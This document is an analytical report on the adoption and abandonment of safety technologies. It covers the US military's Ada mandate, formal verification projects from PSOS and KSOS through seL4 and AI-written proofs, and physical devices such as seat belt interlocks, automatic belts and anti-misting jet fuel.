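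Meanwhile, the military had started to buy much of its software ready-made. Database, network and display software came with interfaces for C programs, but an Ada interface could arrive months or years later and cost more. Payroll and logistics systems consist largely of such products joined together, so connecting them quickly and cheaply was worth more than Ada's checks on the remaining custom code. The objections to Ada were therefore sound for much of the software the mandate covered.

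### The evidence that Ada was better

The committee thought Ada was still the best choice for custom software in weapons. It compared the features of Ada 95, the revised version of the language, with those of C, C++ and Java, and found Ada superior for systems that must react within strict time limits and hardly ever fail. Data from completed projects also favored Ada but were much weaker evidence. The table gives the defects per thousand lines of code in the studies the National Research Council collected.

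| Study | Kind of software | Ada | C | C++ | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeigler (1995) | Compilers and tools | 0.10 | 0.68 | | |
| NASA (1994–95) | Flight dynamics | 2.1 | | | 4.8 |
| Reifer (1996) | Military information systems | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | |
| Reifer (1996) | Embedded weapons | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | |

Stephen Zeigler's comparison is the most careful. It covers a single product with more than a million lines each of C and Ada, and he checked whether differences in staff, difficulty or experience could explain the result. Because a line of code does different amounts of work in different languages, he also counted lines per feature and found that Ada needed 16% more. After that correction, a feature in C still cost 1.37 times as much as one in Ada and had 5.9 times as many defects. But Zeigler worked for Rational, a company that sold Ada tools, and the programmers were a stable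 and highly skilled team. The committee called the study suggestive rather than definitive for other teams and kinds of software.

NASA's figures come from software that did not have to react in real time. Its Ada projects at first looked much cheaper than its Fortran projects because they reused more code, but Fortran teams saved about as much once they copied this approach. A later NASA analysis again found Ada cheaper, by 40%, and the difference in defects persisted throughout. Outsiders could not check Donald Reifer's data because they were proprietary. For information systems, his data showed a line of Ada costing slightly more than a line of C. Jones's figures put C++ ahead of Ada in telecommunications on both cost and defects, but the committee suspected that they mostly reflected his assumptions about how much a line of each language accomplishes.

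No government made Boeing choose Ada, so the company's experience is a useful check. Programmers used Ada for 60% of the systems on the 777 airliner and 70% of the new lines of code. Leonard Tripp of Boeing told the committee that the company had found no correlation between the language a system was written in and the number of problems in it.

The committee also saw a selection problem in its own evidence, since perhaps only the good projects collect or report data. None of the comparative studies had gone through rigorous peer review. Two committee members came from firms that sold Ada products, including Rational. Zeigler and NASA both thought that other factors, such as design, testing and code review, mattered more than the language. The evidence that Ada programs had fewer defects, at least when capable teams wrote them, is stronger than the evidence for savings, although savings were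 the main reason for the mandate. GAO had found in 1989 that the Department had not set up any project to measure them.

### How the mandate ended

Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary in charge of the policy, had asked the Council for its review. In its October 1996 draft, the committee advised him to keep the requirement for "warfighting" software and drop it for everything else. This meant programs such as weapon control and electronic warfare, where commercial products barely existed or were not reliable enough. The chairman, Barry Boehm, explained in Nextgov's *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use* that the committee had avoided the broader term "command and control" because it also included logistics and other support systems, where Ada offered no advantage. The committee also wanted the Department to spend about $15 million a year on Ada's tools and training, or drop the requirement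 entirely.

Paige had supported Ada for years, but he went further than the committee and ended the requirement to use Ada in weapons as well. In a March 1997 email, which Gwinn (1997) posted online, he wrote that "the mandates have not worked" for weapons, command or business systems, except where he had personally forced the issue. Keller reported that Paige believed engineers who resented an order might accept a recommendation.

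In a memorandum of 29 April, *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, Paige (1997) told the armed services to choose languages by weighing lifetime cost, risk and the ability of systems to work together. They had to consider Ada but no longer needed a waiver to choose another language. A formal revision of the directive would follow. Brown (1997), in *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo*, confirmed for the Pentagon's policy office that the change took effect at once. Paige's memorandum does not mention the 1990 act, which had applied only where Ada was cost-effective.

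Paige had also promised in the email to keep supporting Ada with about $15 million a year. But the Department's 1998 budget request included no money for the Ada Joint Program Office, which had managed the language since 1980. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reported that the office would close that September and hand compiler testing to an association of compiler vendors. By then, a Pentagon official had assured Congress that Ada was "a commercial success". Drew Hamilton, a former head of the office, objected that the vendors were ill-equipped to do the testing.

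### Ada without a mandate

Some vendors did well at first. Keller (2000), in *Ada business rebounds in post-mandate software world*, quotes John Carbone of Green Hills Software, whose Ada business was growing by 40 to 50% a year and included work on the B-52 bomber and the future Joint Strike Fighter. Several people in the industry thought the mandate had put off civilian customers. But Carbone acknowledged that overall demand was not growing quickly and that his company was taking business from competitors that were moving away from Ada. Keller quoted only firms that still sold Ada tools, so his account is open to survivorship bias.

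The Joint Strike Fighter became the F-35, and its developers wrote most of the new software in C++. Lockheed Martin published strict rules in 2005 to keep programmers away from the language's more dangerous features. The previous fighter, the F-22, had relied mainly on Ada. Without a mandate, developers therefore chose C++ over Ada for most of the new software on the largest new project in the field where the committee had found Ada strongest.

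Ada is still used in aviation, rail and defence, and the International Organization for Standardization published a new version of the language standard in 2023. Ada programs run in the Eurofighter Typhoon and the Boeing 777, in the signalling of French high-speed trains and in the driverless trains of the Paris metro. These examples don't show what share of the software in those fields is now written in Ada.

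The Ada community also produced SPARK, a subset of the language that began in Britain in the 1980s. SPARK leaves out or restricts features that make a program hard to analyse, and lets programmers state what must be true before and after each operation. Its tools then try to prove, before the program runs, that no run-time check can fail. In the weapon station example, they would have to prove that the calculation always gives a number from one to eight. They would also have flagged the conversion on Ariane 5, unless the engineers had specified that such a large number could not occur. Britain's air traffic controllers use a SPARK system to predict conflicts between flights, and the chip maker Nvidia has adopted the language for some of its security-critical code. SPARK is the most widely used result of proof-based development in Ada, but only a small part of the already small Ada community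 uses it.

American policy has recently returned to one of the problems that Ada addressed. Memory-safe languages prevent errors such as reading past the end of a list, which attackers often exploit. *Memory Safe Languages*, published in June 2025 by the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, urges but does not require developers to move to such languages, including Ada, C#, Go, Java, Python and Rust. Most of the languages it lists are far more popular than Ada, and the Pentagon's research agency chose Rust for a project it began in 2024 to convert old C code automatically. Other languages have partly superseded Ada, since they now do much of the checking that once set it apart.

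The rules requiring Ada in 1983, 1987 and 1990 are poor evidence of adoption, because each time programmers' practice did not match them. Usage figures are better evidence, but they support different verdicts depending on the target, so the target has to be fixed before anyone looks at them. For all military software, the target in the act of 1990, Ada made up about a quarter of mission-critical code seven years after the 1987 directive, and a smaller share of administrative systems. It made up 2% of American software as a whole. In custom software for weapons, it was the leading language, and some organisations in that niche have kept choosing it for almost thirty years without being ordered to.

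## What happened to the programmes to prove software correct?

Ada's checks catch certain kinds of mistake. From the early 1970s the US military also paid for a stronger check, mathematical proof that a computer system would do what its designers required. Formal methods, the techniques for doing this, involve describing a system's intended behaviour in a language with exact rules, then using logic or exhaustive search to establish whether the system behaves that way.

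### A proof and what it leaves open

Suppose a program must return the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The specification sets three conditions on the result r:

1. r ≥ x
2. r ≥ y
3. r = x or r = y

The program is:

```
if x >= y then return x
else return y
```

The proof covers both branches. If x ≥ y, the program returns x. Condition 1 holds because x equals itself, condition 2 because x ≥ y, and condition 3 because r is x. Otherwise, y is larger and the program returns y, which meets all three conditions in the same way. There are no other cases, so the program is correct for every pair of numbers. To show this by testing with 64-bit numbers, a tester would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs.

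Suppose someone forgets to include condition 3 in the specification. A program that returns |x| + |y| then meets the specification, because that sum is never smaller than x or y, but for 3 and 5 it returns 8. The proof would be valid even though the program is useless, so somebody still has to judge whether the specification is right.

A proof also depends on assumptions about whatever runs the program. The best-known modern proof, reported in *seL4*, assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written machine instructions all work. The newsletter Computer Things points out that even a chip with a proven design could have a back door added in the factory, and calls verifying the whole process "too hard for anybody but the richest countries".

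The word "proof" can also cover very different amounts of work. A design proof shows that a detailed description of a system meets a requirement, for example that secret data never reaches a user without clearance. A code proof shows that the actual program matches that description. Most of the early programmes were meant to produce code proofs but completed, at best, part of a design proof.

### PSOS and KSOS

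In the early 1970s, teams authorised to test military computers by trying to break into them almost always succeeded, even after expensive repairs. Secret and unclassified work therefore couldn't safely be kept on the same computer. Proving software correct seemed to offer security that didn't depend on how clever the next attacker was.

SRI International, a research institute in California, began designing the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973. *A Provably Secure Operating System* (Neumann, Robinson and colleagues, 1975) names the US Army's electronics command as sponsor. The design relied on capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify one object, such as a file, and list what the holder may do with it. A program without the token cannot reach the file. The hardware was to mark every token with a bit that ordinary instructions could not change, and only two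 instructions could create tokens. SRI arranged the system in 17 layers, each depending only on itself and those below, so that the proof could be done in small pieces.

The PSOS team finished the design in 1980 and continued related research until 1983, but produced a specification of about 400 pages rather than a working system. In *PSOS Revisited*, Neumann and Feiertag acknowledge that the team carried out only "some simple illustrative proofs". The team's 1980 report had already suggested that the P in PSOS might stand for "potentially" rather than "provably" secure.

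Neumann and Feiertag blame the market for the lack of adoption, because manufacturers did not want to depart radically from mainstream machines and few customers demanded secure ones. The Defense Department's researchers also turned to a rival approach in the 1980s, the small security kernel. These are the designers' own explanations, given two decades later, and they do not address the quality of the design. The two do concede one technical difficulty, which is that strict layering is hard to maintain when programmers keep changing a system at every level, as they now usually do.

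Parts of PSOS lasted longer. Honeywell and its offshoot Secure Computing Corporation used its ideas about typed objects in several systems, including the Sidewinder firewall. Neumann returned to capabilities with Robert Watson of Cambridge. In *Capabilities Revisited* (Neumann and Watson, 2010), they describe a new joint project and admit that capabilities had "seen relatively little use in general-purpose computing". That project became CHERI. In 2022, almost fifty years after PSOS began, the chip designer Arm released an experimental processor based on CHERI, so capability hardware was again at the prototype stage.

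The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) had the more practical aim of replacing Unix on an existing minicomputer. Several defence agencies funded it from 1977. Its designers put the main security decisions into a kernel, a small core that every other program must go through to reach data. This meant they had to prove properties of only the kernel and a few trusted programs.

According to Ford Aerospace's *Secure Minicomputer Operating System (KSOS) Final Report* (1981), a tool turned the kernel's specification into about 1,800 candidate theorems about which data a process could reach. The engineers ran the prover overnight, and it exposed several subtle security flaws in a specification that people had already examined very carefully. Ford Aerospace describes the proving as entirely automated after the initial setup, but Perrine (2002), in *The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)*,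 recalls "extensive human assistance".

KSOS fell well short in other respects. The engineers verified an earlier version of the kernel specification but not the one that matched the delivered system, and they verified none of the specifications for the trusted programs outside the kernel. Because they lacked money, they did a code proof for only a small, greatly simplified part of the kernel. KSOS was also about ten times slower than Unix, when the target was no more than twice as slow.

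The armed forces used KSOS anyway, but only in a few specialised systems. From 1981 another contractor, Logicon, developed it further, and it ran in Navy and Air Force "guards", which control what information passes between networks at different levels of secrecy. Logicon's successor version for the newer VAX computer got as far as its first user login. The Defense Department then cancelled it in September 1988 along with many other computer security projects, according to Perrine, who gives no further reason.

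Other teams had similar trouble. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40% of a kernel but never finished. The Defense Department chose a proposal with a formally verified kernel for its Autodin II network, but the project ran two and a half years late, and in 1982 the department cancelled it in favour of a more conventional design based on encryption. One project did finish, verifying a program of just over 4,000 lines for encrypting network traffic. Highly trained specialists produced two to six verified lines a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

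### The A1 class and the VAX kernel

In August 1983 the Defense Department published criteria for rating the security of commercial computer systems, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. Ratings ran from D up to A1, which required a proof of the design. An early draft had a higher class, A2, for systems with verified code. Schaefer, who helped write the book, explains in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that A2 was dropped because nobody could yet meet it. Robert Boyer and J Moore, whose theorem prover had been used for KSOS, objected that a proven design was no reason to trust code that other people had written separately.

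The May 1982 draft listed four candidates for A1, a small cohort chosen before anyone knew the outcome. Honeywell's SCOMP received the rating. KVM/370, a secure version of an IBM system, met the A1 requirements for proof but would have failed a much more basic requirement because its kernel could not identify individual users. KSOS did not get a rating, and the fourth candidate, SACDIN, was an Air Force communications network rather than a product for sale. The count of one success in four understates the influence of KSOS, because Honeywell had based its software on the KSOS design.

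Very few products followed SCOMP. The ones usually listed are Boeing's secure local network and GEMSOS, a kernel from the small company Gemini. SCOMP's developers had found their proof tools slow and had to do much of the analysis by hand, but Schaefer puts most of the blame on the evaluation process. The Orange Book's writers disagreed about what its wording meant. Settling one point could take months or years, during which the manufacturer had to keep paying its developers without knowing whether the design would pass. Some companies gave up because their hardware had become obsolete by then.

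Many buyers asked for A1 when a much lower class would have been enough. But when only one product was rated B2, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force require that class because the requirement would be anticompetitive. Even at the centre that ran the scheme, Schaefer could not persuade the director and most office chiefs to use the products the centre had approved.

Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on its own A1 candidate, a kernel that split one VAX computer into several isolated virtual machines. Karger, Zurko and colleagues write in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that the kernel preserved "the standard interfaces and applications" of Digital's two operating systems, so customers could keep their existing software. To guard against sabotage, the company kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory.

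Digital cancelled the VAX kernel in 1990, before selling it. People involved have said the main reason was poor expected sales, with American export controls on such secure systems shrinking the market further. Unlike PSOS, the VAX kernel was a running system that kept customers' software usable, but it still wasn't worth selling. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) later drew lessons for newer systems from its architecture.

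### VIPER and the British standard

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, developed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for uses where a fault could kill people. The laboratory kept the chip simple so that mathematicians could link its specification to its circuits through a series of increasingly detailed descriptions. Avra Cohn at Cambridge proved the first link and part of the second. For the later links, down to the logic gates, the laboratory relied partly on informal argument and systematic simulation.

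The dispute was over whether this proved the chip correct. The Ministry had licensed the technology to Charter Technologies, and publicity described VIPER as formally proven. Cohn warned in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that a proof can cover only a description of a chip, not the physical chip, and that her own work did not reach the most detailed descriptions. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who reviewed VIPER for NASA, also concluded that the laboratory had not formally verified it in full.

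Charter sued the Ministry in 1991, alleging that it had misrepresented the proof. The company went into liquidation before a court heard the case, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. VIPER had few users, but the lawsuit may not be the reason. A new processor without much software or a large manufacturer behind it would have had trouble attracting users anyway.

In the same year, according to the chronology in *Shelves of Technical Books*, the Ministry issued an interim version of Defence Standard 00-55, which required proof for the most safety-critical systems. At least one project took the requirement seriously. Praxis, a British software company, built a system that advises when helicopters can safely land on ships, and wrote it in SPARK, the provable subset of Ada. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000), by Steve King and colleagues, reported that proofs about the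 specification had found faults more efficiently than the most efficient phase of testing. This was a single system, studied by people close to the project, but the result contradicts the common assumption that proof must cost more than testing.

The Ministry revised 00-55 in 1997 and kept formal methods in it. In 2004 it replaced the standard with a new issue of the more general 00-56, which required contractors to make a convincing case that their system was safe but let them choose the evidence. The change was part of a broader policy of setting goals and using civilian standards where possible, not a finding that proof had failed. The Ministry reused the number 00-55 in the following decade for a new standard that also let contractors choose their methods. The British requirement for formal methods lasted 13 years, about as long as the Pentagon's requirement for Ada.

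### What succeeded later

Chip makers were the first large industry to use formal methods routinely. In 1994 customers found that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions, and the company set aside $475 million to cover the consequences. A manufacturer can't correct the circuits of a chip it has already sold, so it has a strong reason to find faults before sale. AMD soon began proving its arithmetic circuits correct with ACL2, a direct descendant of Boyer and Moore's prover. Most chip makers relied more on model checking, a technique from the early 1980s in which a program automatically searches the states a design can reach. Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported in 2009 that Intel had replaced conventional coverage-driven testing with formal verification for the part of its Core i7 that carries out instructions.

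In software, the most direct successor to PSOS and KSOS is seL4, a kernel with 8,700 lines of C that, like PSOS, controls access with capabilities. Researchers in Australia completed its code proof in 2009. Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified* lists later extensions of the proof to several kinds of processor and to binary code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the extension to binary code, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

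The table compares some of the best-known successes, including CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, and HACL*, a library of encryption routines.

| Project | What the team checked | Published effort | Old method or new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7 (2009) | Circuits that carry out instructions | About 20 person-years | New automated tools |
| CompCert (2009) | Most of the translation from C to machine code | About 3 person-years | New compiler, in a prover begun in the 1980s |
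| seL4 (2009) | Kernel code in C | About 20 person-years | New kernel and proof, older capability idea |
| Amazon's TLA+ models (from 2011) | Designs of cloud services | Two to three weeks for an engineer to learn | Old method, with a later automatic checker |
| HACL* (2017) | Encryption routines | About a week to several months per routine | New language and library |

These projects proved such different things that no single figure can describe the effort verification takes, but seL4 does allow a rough comparison with the 1980s. It took 20 person-years to verify 8,700 lines, or about two lines a day at 220 working days a year. Nine of those person-years went into general tools and libraries, and the team estimated that it could do a similar project again in about six, or between six and seven lines a day. The encryption project of the early 1980s produced two to six lines a day, so specialists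 were not producing verified code much faster a generation later. The better tools let them complete a far more demanding proof about a whole kernel, which the teams of the 1970s had been unable to do.

The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, ran seL4 on unmanned military vehicles, including a Boeing helicopter. Company engineers, rather than proof specialists, did most of the work of adapting the existing software. The carmaker NIO has also used the kernel in its vehicles. But general-purpose computers still run operating systems far too large for anyone to have proved correct.

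CompCert has a narrower market, made up of companies that must justify their compiler to a safety regulator. The best independent evidence that it is correct comes from Xuejun Yang and colleagues, who in 2011 fed randomly generated programs to C compilers and found hundreds of bugs. They found bugs that produced wrong code in every other compiler they tested, but none in the verified parts of CompCert. The bugs they did find in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover at the time.

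Amazon's engineers adopted an old method, TLA+, with few changes. Leslie Lamport published the logic behind it in the early 1990s, and an automatic checker followed in 1999. The engineers write a short model of, for example, how a database copies data between machines, and the checker looks for a sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), by Chris Newcombe and colleagues, describes an error in a database design that appeared only after 35 steps and that testing and review had missed. Checking the model does not prove the running code correct. By 2025, Amazon's Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai had reported that many engineers found TLA+ difficult and that several teams used P, a newer language closer to ordinary programming.

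Verified cryptography reached far more people. Mozilla put a routine from HACL* into its Firefox browser in 2017, and Google soon added code from another verified project to the cryptography library Chrome uses. Each routine is small and has an exact mathematical specification, and the verified versions were as fast as the code they replaced. Programmers working on the rest of the browser didn't have to learn anything or change how they worked, whereas PSOS would have required new hardware and a new way of building all the software that ran on it.

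French engineers used the B method, which develops a program and its proof together, for the driverless Paris metro line that opened in 1998, and signalling companies still use it. Airbus used Astrée to check the flight control software of its A340 and A380 for run-time errors, as Booz Allen's *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy* notes. Astrée needs no hand-written proof, but it checks only for certain kinds of error.

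Engineers adopted TLA+ and the B method late or gradually, in much the form their inventors had conceived. In most of the other cases, they adopted something new that drew on earlier research. Formal methods as a field did find industrial users, but organisations did not end up adopting PSOS, the A1 class or VIPER, although some of the people and ideas involved went on to more successful work. A list of precedents that gives "formal methods" as one late success therefore omits the programmes that were not adopted.

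### Surveys of projects that finished

In 1993, Dan Craigen, Susan Gerhart and Ted Ralston published an international survey of formal methods in industry. They studied 12 projects in detail, including the shutdown system of a Canadian nuclear power station and a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (2009), Jim Woodcock and colleagues collected questionnaires on 62 projects. Respondents reported better quality in 92% of the projects and worse quality in none. They reported savings in time or money more often than increases, although for many projects they saw no effect or had no data.

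Both surveys looked for projects that had used formal methods in industry. Woodcock and colleagues found theirs through the literature, mailing lists and personal contacts. Such samples were unlikely to include a project like PSOS, which had no product whose quality anyone could compare, or a company that considered formal methods and decided against them. The people who filled in the questionnaires had often championed the method. The 92% is evidence that completed projects satisfied the people who ran them, but it doesn't measure what share of attempts succeeded. Finding 62 projects in a worldwide industry is consistent with either healthy growth or near-total neglect.

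Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol surveyed 130 specialists, most of them academics, for *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*. About seven in ten named engineers' lack of training as an obstacle to wider use, and about two thirds blamed academic tools that were limited or poorly maintained. These experts had good reason to know the obstacles, but people who had rejected formal methods might have listed different ones, such as having no need for them.

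Surveys of whole industries are more useful for estimating a rate. The Wilson Research Group regularly asks chip designers which verification techniques their projects use, formal or not. In recent rounds, roughly a third have reported using formal tools to check properties of their designs. That counts as adoption in one industry under this report's definition, about three decades after model checking was invented. I know of no sign of comparably wide use in software.

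### Proofs written by AI

The labour of writing proofs has limited formal methods since the 1970s, and language models may remove much of that labour. Booz Allen describes the usual arrangement, in which a model writes a candidate proof and a conventional proof checker accepts or rejects it. The model can be wrong many times with little harm, because the checker discards the failures. Someone relying on a proof checker is in a much better position than a judge in an AI debate, who has to rely on her own judgement.

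In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested the idea by giving language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asking for programs with proofs that a checker would accept. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with a lot of built-in automation, 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean, where proofs need more explicit steps. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved considerably since then, so these figures are best read as a minimum. The tasks were mostly small, self-contained programs with specifications already written.

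In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, described a larger example. A colleague had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, to produce a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, with a machine-checked proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This is a meaningful guarantee, but zlib is an unusually convenient target because one short sentence captures its most important requirement. Most business software can't be specified so simply, and a wrong specification would let a model prove the wrong program correct, as in the example of |x| + |y|.

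There is much less evidence on the cost of AI-written proofs than on their success rates. Running the model is only part of the cost, because people still have to write the specification, check that it matches what they intend, and maintain the proof when the program changes. Nobody has yet shown what such a proof would cost for a new system comparable to seL4, from specification to maintenance.

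Industrial use was growing before these tools arrived, particularly at Amazon, so current growth can't be credited to AI alone. The stronger claims are still forecasts. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann titled his widely read December 2025 essay *Prediction: AI Will Make Formal Verification Go Mainstream*. DARPA is funding a programme called PROVERS, which, according to the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, "makes formal methods accessible to the engineers". The Pentagon funded work towards much the same goal in the 1970s. This time the proofs themselves are becoming cheap to produce, and whether companies then want them will test how far cost was ever the main obstacle.

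## Which safety devices were dropped, repealed or overtaken?

Safety devices in physical engineering have also gone unused, although most of them require less of their users than Ada or a proof tool does. The six cases below were chosen because the devices failed to gain or keep adoption, at least for a time, so they can't be used to estimate an adoption rate, and neither can a list of precedents. But official records often show why people decided against a device, and whether that decision reduced safety or was sound. This distinction affects how to interpret any adoption rate, because if organisations rejected only the methods that didn't work, the rate could be very low without anyone being less safe.

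### The interlock that Congress banned

In the early 1970s, most Americans did not wear seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety rules for American cars, wanted protection that worked without the driver doing anything, chiefly airbags. When it became clear that airbags would be late, NHTSA required every new car from 15 August 1973 to have an ignition interlock as a stopgap. The interlock kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. The previous year's cars had only a light and a buzzer, and drivers had silenced the buzzer by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind them. The interlock counted a belt only if someone fastened it after sitting down.

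The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of devices meant to increase belt use, found only one study that NHTSA had funded before issuing the rule. The researchers fitted rental cars with different systems and found no significant difference between the interlock and a buzzer. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect any such system in their own car. On the road, the interlock at first did much better than the study had suggested.

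| Observations | Belt use with the interlock | Belt use without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rental cars, before the rule | 56% | 49–51% with a buzzer, 23% with no device |
| 138 sites in six urban areas, published 1975 | 59% | 28% in 1973 cars with a buzzer |
| 19 cities, published 1976 | 67% | 28% in 1973 cars with a buzzer |
| A later survey, after the repeal | 29% in 1974 cars | 21% in 1976 cars |

The last row comes from an NHTSA survey reported in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. By then, many owners had disconnected the interlock or found a way round it.

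Congress had already abolished the requirement, after 14 and a half months. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), Gerald Ford called the interlock "intensely unpopular with the American motorist" and "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual", though he urged everyone to buckle up. Under the new law, as later worded in the U.S. Code, a safety standard also could not "require or allow" a manufacturer to comply by using an interlock, or a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. NHTSA adopted a reminder of four to eight seconds instead, then tested it on drivers leaving a rental car terminal in Phoenix. Of those who had the reminder, 13.1% wore their belts, compared with 12.8% of those without any reminder.

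The repeal was a loss for safety. The interlock had roughly doubled belt use, its replacement had no measurable effect, and by 1983 only 14% of drivers wore a belt. The loss was smaller than the first surveys suggest, because the interlock's effect was already wearing off. Some objections to the interlock were practical. Drivers could not even let the engine idle without buckling up, and *Alternatives to Mandatory Passive Restraint Systems*, a background paper by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes the public anger to technical problems. State laws requiring belt use eventually did what the interlock was meant to, and national belt use reached 68% in 1995.

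Congress relaxed the ban in 2012. Under the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts*, NHTSA still may not require an interlock but may accept one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has since tried a version that locks the gearshift instead of the ignition. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, the gearshift lock raised belt use more than an improved reminder did, although 6 of the 16 part-time belt users who tried it sat on the belt, waited for the lock to release or unbuckled during the trip. NHTSA has kept to reminders. It issued stricter requirements for them in January 2025, then postponed the compliance dates in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026).

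### Automatic belts

After the interlock, NHTSA went back to protection that didn't depend on the driver. A 1984 rule required manufacturers to fit it to 10% of their 1987 cars and to every car built after 1 September 1989. They could choose airbags or automatic belts, and at first most chose belts. In the most popular design, a motor pulled a shoulder belt along a rail above the door when the driver turned on the ignition. Other designs attached the belt to the door, so that it wrapped around the occupant as the door closed.

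Registration figures in NHTSA's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Occupant Protection* (1992) show that 6.1 million of the 8.7 million cars of the 1990 model year, or 70%, had automatic belts, which was adoption by any reasonable threshold. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Systems and Their Use* (1996) reported that only 1.5% of new cars still offered them.

Automatic belts got more people to wear a belt. In 1991, observers in 19 cities found that 97% of drivers wore the belt in cars with motorised belts that could not be disconnected, compared with about 56% in cars of similar age with ordinary belts. But the motor moved only the shoulder belt. Drivers had to fasten a separate lap belt by hand, and in a North Carolina survey only 29% did so. Without the lap belt, a person can slide under the shoulder belt in a crash.

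NHTSA compared the risk of death in cars with automatic belts or airbags to the risk in cars with ordinary belts worn as rarely as in 1983. The risk was 16% lower with motorised belts that could not be disconnected, 10% lower with the most common type of door-mounted belt, and 23% lower with airbags and ordinary belts. The margins of error overlapped, so NHTSA did not claim to have proved which system was best.

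Automatic belts fell out of use because more drivers were buckling up on their own. By the end of 1991, 42 states had belt laws and 59% of drivers wore belts. A driver who buckles up anyway gains little from a motorized belt, and an ordinary belt holds the hips as well as the chest. Many automatic belts were also cumbersome and unreliable. Buyers preferred airbags with ordinary belts, and in 1991 Congress made that combination compulsory for cars built after 1 September 1997. Automatic belts are a superseded method, meaning one no longer needed because another does its job, and dropping them did not make anyone less safe.

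The 1984 rule may have saved more lives by prompting state seat belt laws than through automatic belts. Under the rule, the requirement for automatic protection would be cancelled if two thirds of Americans were living under state belt laws by April 1989, so car manufacturers paid for a huge lobbying campaign in favour of such laws. They missed the target and the requirement stood, but most states passed a law anyway, and NHTSA called its rule the catalyst. Someone who judged the rule only by how many cars have automatic belts today would call it a complete failure.

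### Anti-misting fuel

People sometimes survive the impact of an aircraft crash and then die in the fire. Fuel pouring from a torn tank breaks up into a fine mist, which catches fire easily. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worked on anti-misting kerosene, jet fuel with an additive called FM-9 that was meant to keep the mist from forming. But the engines needed the fuel to break up easily, so each one had to have a degrader, a device that undid the additive's effect just before the fuel burned.

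By 1980, laboratory work had gone well enough for the FAA to plan a full-scale crash test with NASA. According to the FAA's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987), the test was meant to verify that the fuel could prevent ignition or keep a fireball from growing, and to show that it worked in a real aircraft. The FAA intended to use the results when considering new regulations. The test aircraft, a Boeing 720, first made 14 flights with a crew on board. On 1 December 1984, pilots on the ground flew it empty by remote control into a dry lakebed in California.

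The aircraft was meant to slide on its belly into steel obstacles that would cut open the wing tanks, but its left wing dug into the lakebed first, and a large fire broke out. The damage was so extensive that the cabin fire experiments on board produced little data. In *Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration*, Hayduk (1986) lists several unplanned effects of the impact. It released hydraulic fluid and large amounts of fuel that had already been through the degraders, created unusually hot ignition sources, and let fuel into the lower fuselage. The engine part of the demonstration succeeded, since the Boeing was the first aircraft to fly entirely on the new fuel.

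The FAA then abandoned the fuel, according to the description of a short NASA film about the test. It is hard to say whether that was the right decision. Hayduk reports a general view that the crash was much more severe than planned and unlike the survivable crashes in which the fuel would help. On that view, the test did not show that the fuel failed in the conditions it was meant for. But the FAA and NASA concluded that the crash had been survivable, so it was at least an example of an accident in which some passengers might have needed the fuel to prevent a serious fire, and it did not. Real crashes are also unplanned, and airlines that had to put a degrader on every engine could reasonably expect protection in more than a narrow range of accidents. The decision was defensible, but a single badly controlled test was weak evidence for it.

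The same aircraft carried two simpler fire precautions: emergency lights near the floor and seat covers that slow the burning of the cushions. That October, before the crash, the FAA had issued rules requiring both in airliners. Neither affected the engines or the fuel supply. Passengers therefore got some protection from the hazard that anti-misting fuel was meant to address, even though the fuel never came into use.

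### Automatic train protection in Britain

Automatic train protection (ATP) monitors a train's speed and the signals ahead, and brakes if the driver fails to. In 1989, Anthony Hidden's inquiry into the Clapham Junction crash, which had killed 35 people, recommended ATP for the British network. ATP would not have prevented that crash, because faulty wiring had made a signal show the wrong colour. According to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*, Hidden wanted ATP fitted after pilot schemes on two lines, but in 1995 the authorities dropped the plan for the whole network because of its cost.

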